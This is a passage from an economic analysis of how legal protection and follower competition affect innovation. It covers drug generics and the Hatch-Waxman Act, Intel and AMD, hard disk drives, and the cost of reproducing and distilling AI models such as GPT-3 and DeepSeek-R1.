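A generic is a copy of a drug with the same active ingredient. Its maker skips the search for a molecule and nearly all of the trials, and only has to show that the copy works in the body the same way as the original. If showing this cost $10 million, an invented figure, the imitation cost ratio would be 0.02 for an original that cost $500 million and 0.004 for one that cost $2.6 billion. Both ratios are far below the average of 0.65 in Mansfield's study, so the dispute over the cost of new drugs hardly affects the comparison.

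The ratio is this low partly because of the law. A generic is cheap to develop because the regulator accepts the original company's trials as evidence that the copy is safe and effective, so the copier doesn't have to run its own.

### The Hatch-Waxman bargain

Before 1984, American law treated a company's trial results as a trade secret. That year, the Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act, usually called the Hatch-Waxman Act, created a short approval process that lets makers of generics rely on those results. In exchange, it gave the developers of new drugs longer protection.

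Part of that protection is data exclusivity. For five years after approving a new chemical drug, the regulator may not approve a generic version, even if the drug has no valid patent.

The Hatch-Waxman Act also restores some of the patent life that a company loses during testing. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file when they discover the molecule. The act adds half a year for each year the drug spent in clinical trials. The extension cannot exceed five years or bring protection after approval to more than 14 years.

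A company that wins approval 12 years after filing its patent has eight years of patent life left. If trials took six of those 12 years, it gets three more, so it can sell the drug for 11 years before generics arrive. *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development* (DiMasi and Paquette, 2004) puts the actual average at about 11 to 12 years.

Under Hatch-Waxman, generic companies can challenge a drug's patent before it expires, and a successful challenger shares the market with the original company for six months before other generics can enter. Branstetter and colleagues report that challenges rose from 1 in 1994 to 230 in 2010, and that by the end of the 2000s they accounted for more than 40% of generic entry. Generics made up 43% of American prescriptions in 1996 and 72% in 2008.

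The original companies responded by filing more patents on each drug. Durvasula and Ouellette, in *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race*, find that the number of patents per drug has risen sharply over four decades, while the average time without generic competition has changed little. The extra patents may only have offset the extra challenges.

According to Gaessler and Wagner, companies also often launch an improved version of their own drug shortly before the original loses its protection. Delaying copies for longer could therefore postpone these improvements, though most of them are small.

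### Rivals that race instead of copying

A follow-on drug is a different molecule that resembles the first drug in its class or works in the same way. The cholesterol drug lovastatin, for example, reached the American market in 1987, and pravastatin, which acts on the same enzyme, followed in 1991. The developer of a follow-on drug runs its own trials and can get its own patent, so it doesn't have to wait for the first drug's protection to end.

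Critics call follow-on drugs "me-too" drugs and consider them wasteful copies. DiMasi and Paquette identified 72 drug classes whose first member won American approval between 1960 and 1998, along with 235 follow-on drugs. In the 1970s, the first drug was the only one in its class for an average of 8.2 years. By 1995–98, this had fallen to 1.8 years. The US regulator approved two antibiotics in the same class, clarithromycin and azithromycin, on consecutive days in 1991.

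Nobody could develop a drug from scratch in 1.8 years, so the followers must have started before the first drug was approved. DiMasi and Faden (2011), in *Competitiveness in Follow-on Drug R&D*, examined the development and patent histories of new drug classes over five decades and concluded that companies were racing one another, not imitating successful products. A later study from the same Tufts University research center, summarized by RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, measured how far along the later drugs in 40 classes were when the first drug in each class was approved.

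| Stage that later drugs had reached | First drug approved 1998–2011 | First drug approved 2005–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I or beyond | 66% | 90% |
| Phase II or beyond | 60% | 83% |
| Phase III or beyond | 42% | 57% |

Pharmafile adds that developers had filed a patent somewhere in the world on every later drug before the first drug won approval. The first drug approved had often entered development after its rivals.

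The 90% figure probably exaggerates how common racing is. The Tufts center published the study in 2015, and a company that began imitating a drug approved in 2008 would rarely have finished by then, so the study would have missed many of the slowest followers. The 66% figure is less affected, though it still includes the recent classes. The center receives money from drug companies, and their trade association helped pay for the 2011 article. The industry has an interest in showing that follow-on drugs are not mere copies, but the short gaps between approvals also support that conclusion.

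Drug developers who go second save little time in clinical trials. According to *Timelines of translational science*, follow-on drugs approved from 2010 to 2014 spent an average of 8.9 years in trials, compared with 9.8 years for first-in-class drugs approved in the same period. Followers thus needed about 91% of the leaders' time in trials, while the copiers in Mansfield's study needed about 70% of the innovator's time overall.

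Follow-on drugs can still be useful. About a third of those in the 2004 study received a priority rating, which the regulator gives to drugs that seem to improve on existing treatments. Follow-on drugs can also lower prices, although *Addressing the challenge of high-priced prescription drugs* cites studies finding that prices fall only after the third drug in a class arrives.

By the late 1990s, a new drug typically had more than a decade without generics but only about two years without a similar competitor. The law kept out the cheapest copies but not the innovator's closest rivals, so drug companies remained under competitive pressure despite long protection against copying.

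Europe goes further for rare diseases by giving the first approved drug a period of exclusivity that can also keep out similar drugs. *Does market exclusivity hinder the development of Follow-on Orphan Medicinal Products* looked at 120 follow-on products for diseases that already had an approved drug, and found only one whose developer had stopped work. The company mainly blamed competition from another firm's trial. This suggests the rule did not drive out developers that had already begun, but the study could not count projects that were never started.

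### Drugs that companies did not develop

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, looked for evidence of drugs that companies never developed. Because the patent term starts at discovery, a drug that takes longer to test has less protection left when it reaches the market. If protection matters to companies, they should avoid such drugs.

The economists used cancer to test this. A trial of a cancer drug usually has to show that patients live longer, which takes more time when patients would have survived for years anyway. One trial in men with advanced prostate cancer took 3 years, and another in men with early prostate cancer took 18. If a company had filed a patent at the start of each trial, it would have had 17 years of protection left after the first and 2 after the second, not counting any extension. A private company paid for the short trial,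 and the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

The same pattern appeared across all the cancer trials that Budish and colleagues collected for 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, about 10% of whom survive five years. Just over 6,000 enrolled patients with localized cancer, about 70% of whom survive that long. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. According to IPWatchdog's *Distorting Innovation* (2015), a 10% increase in the five-year survival rate was associated with about 8.7% less research investment.

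A lack of scientific opportunities in early cancers is unlikely to explain why longer survival generally goes with less research. The economists looked at cancers for which regulators accept evidence other than survival, such as an earlier sign that the treatment is working. Trials of these drugs can be short even if patients live for a long time. For these cancers, longer survival did not go with less research.

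Governments also prefer projects that finish sooner, so some decline in research on slow projects may be reasonable. But long delays reduced privately funded trials significantly more than publicly funded ones. All six drugs the US regulator had approved for preventing cancer either relied on evidence other than survival or went through publicly funded trials.

Budish and colleagues estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the longer delays. They could not tell how much of the loss came from the patent system and how much from companies being too impatient for profits. Starting the patent term when a drug goes on sale would fix only the patent problem. The study is therefore good evidence that companies avoid slow projects, but weaker evidence about how many more drugs they would develop if copies arrived later.

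### What happens when a drug loses protection early

Gaessler and Wagner come closer to measuring the effect of protection itself. They studied 2,788 European drug projects, each testing one drug against one disease. In every case, someone had challenged a patent on the drug at the European Patent Office, and the office ruled while the project was under way.

Losing the patent did not always shorten a drug's protection from generics, because European drugs also have data exclusivity. For drugs approved under the rules in force since 2005, this normally keeps generics off the market for ten years. If the patent would have protected the drug for 13 years after approval, losing it would shorten that protection by three years. In about 45% of the projects, the patent would not have outlasted data exclusivity, so losing it would not have shortened the protection at all.

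A simple comparison could mislead because a company may defend its patent harder when the drug looks promising. The researchers therefore used partly accidental differences in who decides each challenge. Each panel has three examiners, and the one who originally granted the patent is among them about 68% of the time, depending largely on who else is available. The panel is about 5 percentage points less likely to invalidate or narrow the patent when that examiner takes part.

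Losing one year of expected protection lowers a project's chance of approval by an estimated 3.5 percentage points, from an average of 30.5%. At that rate, losing three years would cut the chance by about a third. Companies usually gave up soon after the ruling. Losing a year also lowers a project's chance of entering its next stage of testing by an estimated 4.7 points, from an average of 50.7%.

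The effect was clearest for projects that had not gone beyond Phase I. For projects in Phase II or III, when the company has already spent much of the money, the estimated effect was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Larger companies, those with many projects, also reacted strongly, while those with few showed no significant response. Gaessler and Wagner suggest that a large company can move its staff and money to another drug, while a small one may have nothing better to work on. If so, some abandoned projects freed staff and money for others, and total research fell by less than the single-project estimate implies.

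Other features of the study probably make the estimate too low. The researchers measured only the loss of protection in Europe, although companies also sell their drugs elsewhere. People also tend to challenge patents on valuable drugs, which companies are more reluctant to abandon. And the study covers only projects that had already begun, so it misses any projects that companies never started because they expected short protection.

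### Where generics redirected research

Branstetter and colleagues studied how drug companies respond when generics enter their markets. They divided the American drug market from 1998 to 2010 into categories, such as diuretics and cholesterol drugs, and counted the new compounds that each company began testing in each category. They measured generic competition as generics' share of the combined sales, in doses, of generics and the company's own brands.

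When this measure rose by 10%, for example from 50% to 55%, the company started about 6.7% fewer compounds in that category. Other statistical methods gave reductions of roughly 3% to 14%. Compounds that would have been the first of their kind also fell by about 6%, so the decline was not limited to minor variations on old drugs.

Weak research might have caused the generic competition, rather than the reverse, because a company that invents little will eventually have only old drugs that others can copy. The economists partly addressed this by using patent challenges, which brought in generics early for reasons that had less to do with a company's research, and they still found the decline. They found no significant effect on compounds already in Phase II or III, or on drugs for epilepsy, depression and psychosis, where doctors are often reluctant to switch a patient to a cheaper product.

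But total early-stage research rose during the period. Companies moved their effort to categories with fewer generics. Most of the cuts came from companies with weaker research records in the category, while those with the strongest records barely cut back. Across all the companies in a category, a 10% rise in generic competition was associated with only about 1.1% fewer new compounds, a result of borderline statistical significance.

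Companies also moved toward biologics, which are large, complex molecules usually made with living cells. Until 2010, American law had no shortened approval process for copies of biologics, so a company could avoid generic competition by developing a biologic. Some of the shift may therefore reflect the law more than patients' needs.

This redirection could be useful if it moves research from diseases that already have several cheap treatments to diseases that have none. It could also leave patients without improved versions of existing drugs. Branstetter and colleagues do not try to determine which effect is larger.

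Total research rose, but it might have risen faster without generics. One simulation estimated that extending data exclusivity for chemical drugs from 5 years to 12 would produce 228 additional drugs over 40 years, or between five and six a year. Many people in the industry reportedly believe that hundreds of old compounds have undiscovered medical uses. The patents on these compounds have expired, so a company that paid to find a new use would struggle to earn its money back.

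### Why medicines are a special case

Legal delay works well for medicines partly because the product is well defined. A chemical drug is a particular molecule, and a laboratory can test whether a rival's pill contains the same one.

A generic company also needs the regulator's approval before it can legally sell a drug, even if it knows how to make the drug and has a factory ready. The regulator can withhold approval until a certain date, so the delay doesn't depend on keeping the molecule secret. British customs officers, by contrast, had to search for forbidden machine parts at the docks.

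Copying a medicine costs a tiny fraction of what discovering it costs, so Arrow's argument for protecting inventors is unusually strong here. If generics could enter the market on the day a new drug launched, few companies would pay for the clinical trials.

The developer of a biologic would probably keep more of its lead without legal protection than the developer of a simple pill, because biologics are harder to copy. Their complexity makes them difficult to reproduce even after the patents expire, and the maker of a copy generally has to run some clinical trials of its own. The United States approved its first copy of a biologic in March 2015. In Europe, which has allowed such copies for longer, they have arrived later in a drug's life than ordinary generics do, in smaller numbers and at smaller discounts. Yet American law gives biologics 12 years of data exclusivity, compared with five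 for chemical drugs.

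## Intel and AMD: whether a close rival makes the leader innovate faster

Personal computer processors, the chips that run a computer's programs, are a better test than medicines of how a leader behaves without a serious competitor. Drug companies faced close rivals even while the law blocked copies of their drugs. In processors, Intel led for decades and AMD was its only important follower, which makes it possible to ask what Intel would have done alone.

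### From copier to rival

AMD entered the microprocessor market with an unlicensed copy of Intel's 8080. In 1973 engineers leaving Xerox photographed an early sample of the chip and reconstructed its circuits from about 400 pictures. AMD put the copy on sale in 1975, and AMD and Intel then signed an agreement that made such copying legal. In the 1980s AMD also became a licensed second source for Intel's designs, because computer makers such as IBM wanted another supplier in case Intel could not deliver.

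Intel introduced its 386 processor in 1985 and refused to give AMD the design. AMD worked out the design itself, but lawsuits delayed its version until March 1991. AMD's copy of the next Intel processor, the 486, came nearly four years after the original. A seven-year legal fight over the 386 ended in AMD's favor in 1994, but a settlement in 1995 barred AMD from copying the internal code of any Intel processor after the 486.

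AMD now had to design its own processors that could run the same programs as Intel's. In 1996 it bought a small company, NexGen, for its designs. The resulting K6 narrowed Intel's lead in 1997, and AMD caught up in mid-2000 with the Athlon. It did so only after losing the right to copy, which fits the idea that restrictions can force followers to invent. But AMD's lag had already been shrinking, and it could still use many of Intel's patents under license.

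### A simulated Intel without AMD

Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, estimated how quickly processors would have improved if AMD had never existed. Their data, which cover 1993 to 2004, include no period without AMD, so they fitted a model of the industry to the data and then removed AMD from the model.

In the model, each company chooses a price and a research budget every quarter. Its research either makes its processor 20% faster or achieves nothing, and spending more raises the chance of success. A company that is behind gets more from each dollar of research because it can learn from the leader. Computer owners decide every quarter whether to buy a new processor or keep the old one, taking into account the prices and speeds they expect later.

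Goettler and Gordon chose the model's main parameters so that the simulated prices, market shares, speeds and research budgets resembled the real ones. They then ran 10,000 simulations with AMD and 10,000 without it.

| Simulated outcome | Intel and AMD | Intel alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the best processor gets 20% faster in a quarter | 59.9% | 62.4% |
| Average price | $194 | $297 |
| Research spending per quarter | $830 million | $1,672 million |
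| Long-run benefit to buyers | $2,978 billion | $2,857 billion |
| Long-run profits | $408 billion | $567 billion |

In the model, innovation would have been 4.2% faster without AMD. Over ten years, that means about 25 advances instead of 24, which would make the best processor 20% faster. Buyers would still have been worse off by about $12 billion a year, because they would have paid roughly 50% more. Intel alone would have spent twice as much on research as the two companies together for very little extra progress, partly because research spending has diminishing returns in the model.

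The 4.2% difference is small for a model with so many simplifications. For example, each company sells only one processor at a time, and no new companies can enter. In the data, both companies tended to advance more when the gap between them was wider, which points in the same direction but could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that AMD had little effect on the pace of innovation than that it slowed Intel down.

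### Competing with chips already sold

Even as a monopolist, Intel would have had a reason to innovate quickly, because processors hardly ever wear out. In 2004, 82% of people buying a PC already owned one. A company that has sold to nearly everyone can sell more only if its new processors are fast enough to persuade owners to replace their old ones.

The estimates imply that a processor that is 20% faster is worth about $51 to someone who will use it for four years, and that the average owner would pay $48 to avoid the nuisance of changing computers. At the average price of $194, an owner needs about $242 worth of extra speed to justify upgrading. That takes nearly five advances of 20%, or a processor about 2.4 times as fast. At the monopoly price of $297, it takes nearly seven, or a processor about 3.4 times as fast. Buyers in the simulations waited for even bigger improvements, partly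 because they expected better processors to come.

A monopolist also keeps more of the value of each upgrade, since nobody undercuts its price. Competition from AMD gave Intel another reason to innovate, to win customers from a rival, but it also reduced what Intel could earn from an advance. The reduced earnings had a slightly larger estimated effect on innovation.

Goettler and Gordon tested this explanation by simulating companies that ignore how today's sales reduce tomorrow's demand. These companies charge less, and two of them innovate slightly faster than one. A monopoly would also lose its lead in innovation if enough people were buying their first computer, because it could sell to them without improving its product much, while two companies would compete harder for them.

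The result depends on durability in a complicated way, however. When Goettler and Gordon let processors lose some quality each quarter, innovation fell, and it fell faster with two companies than with one. People would use each processor for a shorter time, so they would care less about getting the faster of two rival products.

Companies that rent out AI models are under less pressure than Intel to sell existing customers something better, because a customer who stays with an old model keeps paying for it. The estimate for Intel is therefore a poor guide to how an AI company would behave without followers.

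### How much a follower can learn and sell

Goettler and Gordon also simulated restrictions less extreme than removing AMD, including limits on how much the trailing company can learn from the leader. In these simulations, they gave both companies Intel's brand and research ability.

| What the follower can learn from the leader | Chance of an advance in a quarter |
|---|---|
| As much as in the real industry | 50% |
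| 40% as much | About 69% |
| Nothing | 44% |
| No follower exists | 62% |

When the company that is behind can easily learn from the leader, a lead doesn't last, so neither company spends much on getting ahead. When learning is harder, a lead lasts longer and both companies compete for it. If learning is impossible, they compete hard at first, but eventually one falls too far behind. It stops trying to catch up once the leader is seven advances ahead, which makes the leader's processor about 3.6 times as fast. The leader then slows down too, and innovates less than a monopolist would because its weak rival still sells processors and keeps prices down.

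As learning gets harder, innovation rises until the follower gives up, then drops sharply. If a real industry behaved like this, a government that kept tightening a restriction might see the leader speed up for a while and conclude that tightening it further would work better. But these results come from simulating two equally strong companies, and nobody has observed where a real follower would give up.

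Limits on a follower's sales had much weaker effects. AMD had accused Intel of rewarding computer makers that used only Intel processors, and Intel paid $1.25 billion in 2009 to settle the claims. Goettler and Gordon simulated this kind of exclusion by barring AMD from part of the market. As the barred share grew, innovation rose and then fell. It was fastest when AMD was barred from half the market, but was still only 4.8% faster than with no restriction. Buyers did best when AMD was barred from 40% of the market, because faster progress slightly outweighed higher prices.

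The effect of a rival also depends on what customers want. If buyers care a lot about speed and little about price, two companies innovate faster than one. Each has more to gain from having the better product, and when their products are equally good, either can advance the frontier. Buyers of processors in 1993–2004 were far too sensitive to price for this to happen.

### Intel's delays and AMD's recovery

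The 2010s seem to contradict the finding that Intel would have innovated faster alone. AMD's 2011 design, Bulldozer, was a disappointment, and for about five years AMD hardly competed for the fastest processors. In early 2017, Intel's mainstream desktop processors still had at most four cores (the units that do the computing), the same number Intel had first offered about ten years earlier. Intel had planned to ship chips made with its "10-nanometer" manufacturing process in 2016, but did not produce them in large numbers until 2019.

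AMD recovered in March 2017 with a new design called Ryzen. Its best model had eight cores and cost $499, while Intel charged more than $1,000 for an eight-core desktop processor. That October, Intel began selling mainstream processors with six cores, and a year later it offered eight.

Intel seems to have relaxed when AMD was weak and hurried when AMD returned, though it must have started on the six-core version before Ryzen went on sale, because nobody can design a processor in seven months. AMD's return probably affected when Intel sold its new processors and how much it charged for them. It had much less effect on Intel's manufacturing, which stayed behind schedule for another two years.

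Complacency is also a doubtful explanation for the manufacturing delay. Intel's managers said they had tried to increase the number of transistors on a chip by too much in a single step. The company's research spending rose from about $8 billion in 2011 to about $13 billion in 2017. Shrinking transistors was becoming harder for every manufacturer, and Intel was also spending money on a failed attempt to enter the phone chip market. Slower growth in PC sales may also have weakened its incentive to innovate.

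A single decade could not refute Goettler and Gordon's estimate. They predicted an average difference of about 4% over thousands of simulated histories, which is far too small to detect in one real history where so much else changed. AMD also stayed in the market during the 2010s, so it was more like a follower that has fallen far behind than a missing one. The simulated leader slows down most when its follower is far behind.

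AMD's recovery also shows that a wide gap need not be permanent. AMD gave up its own factories in 2009, and from 2019 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made AMD's main processors with a more advanced process than Intel was using for its desktop chips. AMD could not have recovered this way if a government had cut it off from outside manufacturers.

### Followers and leaders in hard disk drives

The hard disk drive industry had dozens of manufacturers, and the leading ones changed several times, so economists could compare leaders and followers directly. Lerner (1997) found in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* that companies behind the technological leader innovated more than the leader did. The pattern remained after he accounted for differences in technological opportunity and access to finance, and for companies entering and leaving the industry.

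A likely reason is that the leader already has many of the customers a better drive would attract, while a follower can win them from others. Lerner found a weaker pattern where companies made drives for their own computers or where many new companies were entering. In both cases, overtaking a particular rival probably mattered less.

How far a company was behind the leaders mattered here too. *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility* (Franco and Filson, 2000) cites Lerner's evidence that companies close behind the leaders tended to catch up, while those further behind were more likely to leave the industry. Both outcomes are possible in theory. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003), companies build up knowledge as they do research, and under some conditions the one that is behind works harder to catch up.

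Newcomers to the disk drive industry often moved to the next product before established companies did. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) studied the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives in desktop computers between 1981 and 1998. His 2013 draft reports that across several such changes, only about half of the established companies made the new size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

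Established companies were slow to adopt the new size because the new drives would take sales from their old ones, although Igami estimated that they could adopt it more cheaply than newcomers could. To measure the effect of these lost sales, he simulated an industry in which every established company was split in two, with one half selling old drives and the other free to make new ones. In the simulation, the gap between established companies and newcomers shrank by 57%.

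The threat of newcomers, however, gave established companies a reason to move early, since doing so could make the market less attractive to others. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a review of such models, describes a simulation in which established companies ignored this threat, and the number that eventually made the new drives fell by 38%. Shutting out potential followers could therefore slow established companies down, even if none of those followers would have had the better technology.

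Igami's draft also simulated a ban on foreign drives, which reduced innovation and hurt buyers. Broad patents did not speed up innovation. They sometimes made society better off, but only by saving the money that extra competitors would have spent on entering the market.

A company's own earlier products can make it hurry or wait, depending on whether they still earn money. This is why the studies of processors and disk drives seem to disagree. Intel earns nothing more from a processor it has already sold, so it gains by making that processor obsolete. A company still selling 5.25-inch drives made a profit on each one and stood to lose that profit by replacing them. A leader protected from followers is therefore most likely to slow down while its current product is still selling well, like the firm with a 12-month lead in the earlier example.

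## How much cheaper it is to reproduce an AI model than to develop it first

In the simulations of Intel and AMD, the pace of innovation depended partly on how much the trailing company could learn from the leader. AI developers learn a lot from one another, and followers have sometimes matched a leading model for about a tenth of the computing cost. Only part of that saving comes from copying, because anyone who trains a model later also has better chips and methods.

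### GPT-3 and its first open copy

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on its language model GPT-3 but did not release the model's parameters. Meta published OPT-175B, its attempt to reproduce GPT-3, 23 months later. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* estimates what each company spent.

| Estimate | GPT-3 | OPT-175B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million | 0.14 |
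| All computing, including earlier experiments | $49 million | $6 million | 0.12 |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people | 0.44 |

The estimates are rough. GPT-3's total cost could have been anywhere from $15 million to $130 million, and at $15 million the ratio would be 0.4 instead of 0.12.

Meta trained OPT-175B on Nvidia's A100 chips, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 chips OpenAI had used. By then, researchers had also published more about training large models and released free software for doing so. Data was a minor expense, since collecting the raw text for GPT-3 probably cost less than $1.3 million.

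The main obstacle for followers was computing power, followed by expertise. EleutherAI, an independent research group, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded when the study came out. The study estimates that only the top three to seven AI labs could have done it with about $2 million for computing. With $10 million, a team of about four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it, because the larger budget would have covered more mistakes.

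Some rivals needed much less than 23 months. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020. According to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind and Google already had the chips and engineers, but had not realized how useful a model like GPT-3 would be. If OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the research behind it, another developer would probably have discovered this about six months later (the study's range is 1 to 18 months).

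### A partial copy of AlphaFold 2

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its debut, a small academic team had built a similar system called RoseTTAFold. The team knew the main features of AlphaFold 2's design but not the details. DeepMind published those on July 15, 2021, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper appeared.

Epoch AI estimates that training RoseTTAFold took 1.4 billion trillion arithmetic operations, about half as many as AlphaFold 2. But RoseTTAFold was also less accurate, scoring about 80% on a standard measure compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, so the ratio does not show how much computation an equally accurate copy would have needed.

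### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, on January 20, 2025. Raschka puts the lag at 130 days. Epoch AI has heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

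OpenAI had not explained how it trained o1, but o1's results showed that the approach worked. DeepSeek also had its own new general-purpose model, V3, which it turned into R1 with further training.

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 trillion trillion operations to train, and guesses 40 trillion trillion for o1. For the o1 figure, it assumes that OpenAI built o1 from its earlier model GPT-4o and that the extra training added little to the total. Comparing R1 with o1 therefore mostly means comparing V3 with GPT-4o. Those two models were about equally capable. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* gives V3 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5 on a combined score from several tests.

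Much of V3's saving came from its design. Training a model takes about six operations for each parameter it uses on each token of text. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any given token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 trillion trillion operations (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 38 trillion trillion operations.

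DeepSeek's V3 performed at least as well as Llama 3.1, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). DeepSeek therefore matched two American models with about a tenth of the compute, and a more efficient design accounts for much of the difference. DeepSeek may also have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Some analysts infer this from its models' word choices, but Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence.

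### What headline costs leave out

The best-known figure for DeepSeek's spending, $5.576 million, covers only V3's official training run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, and it predates the extra training that produced R1.

Other low figures cover even less. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists a cost of $0.53 million for M1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax. That figure covers three weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on 512 chips, but not the cost of the model MiniMax started with.

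Comparing a follower's final training run with a leader's whole computing budget makes copying look far cheaper than it is. Meta's final run cost 3% of what OpenAI spent on all the computing for GPT-3, including experiments. With Meta's own experiments included, the share is 12%.

Followers also need to run experiments. Rethink Priorities estimates that experiments and failed attempts took about three quarters of the computing budget for GPT-3 and only slightly less for OPT-175B. Epoch AI found that the Chinese followers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. They would not need to run so many experiments if they could simply copy the leaders' methods.

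### Where the savings come from

A developer can save a lot by waiting to reproduce a model. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* uses historical rates of progress, with better algorithms making training 2.8 times as efficient each year and better chips making it 1.4 times as efficient. Together, these cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance almost fourfold a year. At those rates, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $26 million in a year and $6.5 million in two.

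At that rate, costs would have fallen about 14-fold in the 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, more than Meta saved. Meta kept GPT-3's basic recipe because researchers published a better one only after Meta had trained its model. Rethink Priorities estimates that the newer recipe would have cut the computing cost by another factor of about three. Meta's saving is therefore no evidence that copying a model is cheaper than independently developing a similar one at the same date.

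Waiting explains less of the gap between R1 and o1. V3 came out about seven months after GPT-4o, and at Thompson's rate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed would have fallen by nearly half in that time. Better chips don't affect the comparison, because it counts operations, not dollars. The remaining difference is about fivefold, which could reflect DeepSeek's own ideas, what it learned from others, or an error in the guess at o1's compute.

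Followers also learn from published papers and from the people they hire. Nobody has measured how much compute this saves in AI. Epoch AI cites a study of other industries in which a company's market value rose by 2% to 3% when firms working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10%. A benefit of that size does not suggest that learning from other firms could make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute.

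Leaders can also hire from followers, and they pay more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

### How distillation works

Distillation helps followers more than leaders because it requires access to a stronger model. The follower first collects questions, such as math problems and programming tasks. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. It can then discard clearly wrong answers. Finally, it trains its own model, called the student, to produce the saved answers one token at a time.

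In the original form of distillation, the student model learns from the probability the teacher model assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the finished text, which is usually all that an outside customer sees.

Distillation takes very little compute if the follower already has a good student model. In *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, Wani, Page and colleagues (2026) calculated that distilling a version of R1 into a student with 8 billion parameters took about 620 hours on one advanced chip, while training an ordinary model of the same size from scratch took over 2,000 times as much compute.

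That comparison leaves out the cost of the student model, which Alibaba had already trained on trillions of tokens. Distillation added only about 0.05% to the total compute. A company therefore gets the 2,000-fold saving only if it can obtain a student model for free, for example by downloading an open-weight model.

The teacher model's outputs are also cheap. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models using 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI estimates contained about 4 billion tokens. At $20 per million output tokens, the current price of Claude Opus 5.5, these would cost $80,000. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of distilling its models, may have collected 100 billion tokens, which would cost at most $2 million at the same price.

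### What distillation can and cannot transfer

In 2023, researchers found that early imitations of ChatGPT, which were small open models trained on its answers, copied its style much better than its abilities. Wani and colleagues still describe ordinary fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small dataset, as changing a model's style but not its knowledge.

Distillation worked better once teacher models began to write out their reasoning, because a student model could then learn how to reach an answer. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 solved 10% of the problems in AIME, a mathematics competition. After distillation from R1, it solved about 50%, more than twice the share solved by a standard Llama model almost nine times its size.

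The student model's size still limits what it can learn. Epoch AI compared R1 with four versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. In the table, MATH is an easier set of mathematics problems and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
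| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

MATH scores alone overstate how well distillation reproduces a teacher's abilities. Even the smallest student scored 86% as high as its teacher on MATH, but it scored only 36% as high on AIME, and its GPQA score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

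The compute savings vary just as much. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the compute needed to reach a given score on the MATH benchmark by a factor of a hundred or more, but only several-fold for GPQA. A company that wants one narrow skill can therefore save far more compute than one that wants a broadly capable model.

There is less evidence on broad ability. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as much text. Its developers also used techniques other than distillation, so distillation alone probably accounts for only part of that reduction. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to be several times smaller than the models they learned from. People who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time, but mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

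Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broadly capable model several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Many followers would need roughly a tenfold reduction to match the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs to a third, a follower with 10% of the leader's compute can do as much as it could with 30% without distillation.

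Distillation also can't replace all of a follower's own training. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning, which takes compute and specialized software. The follower can learn only from models it can access, so if a leader keeps its best model private, the follower can't train on that model's answers.

### Why cheaper training also helps leaders

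Training costs have fallen quickly for everyone. A standard image-recognition model that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of falling costs. More developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer can reach a higher level for the same money (the performance effect).

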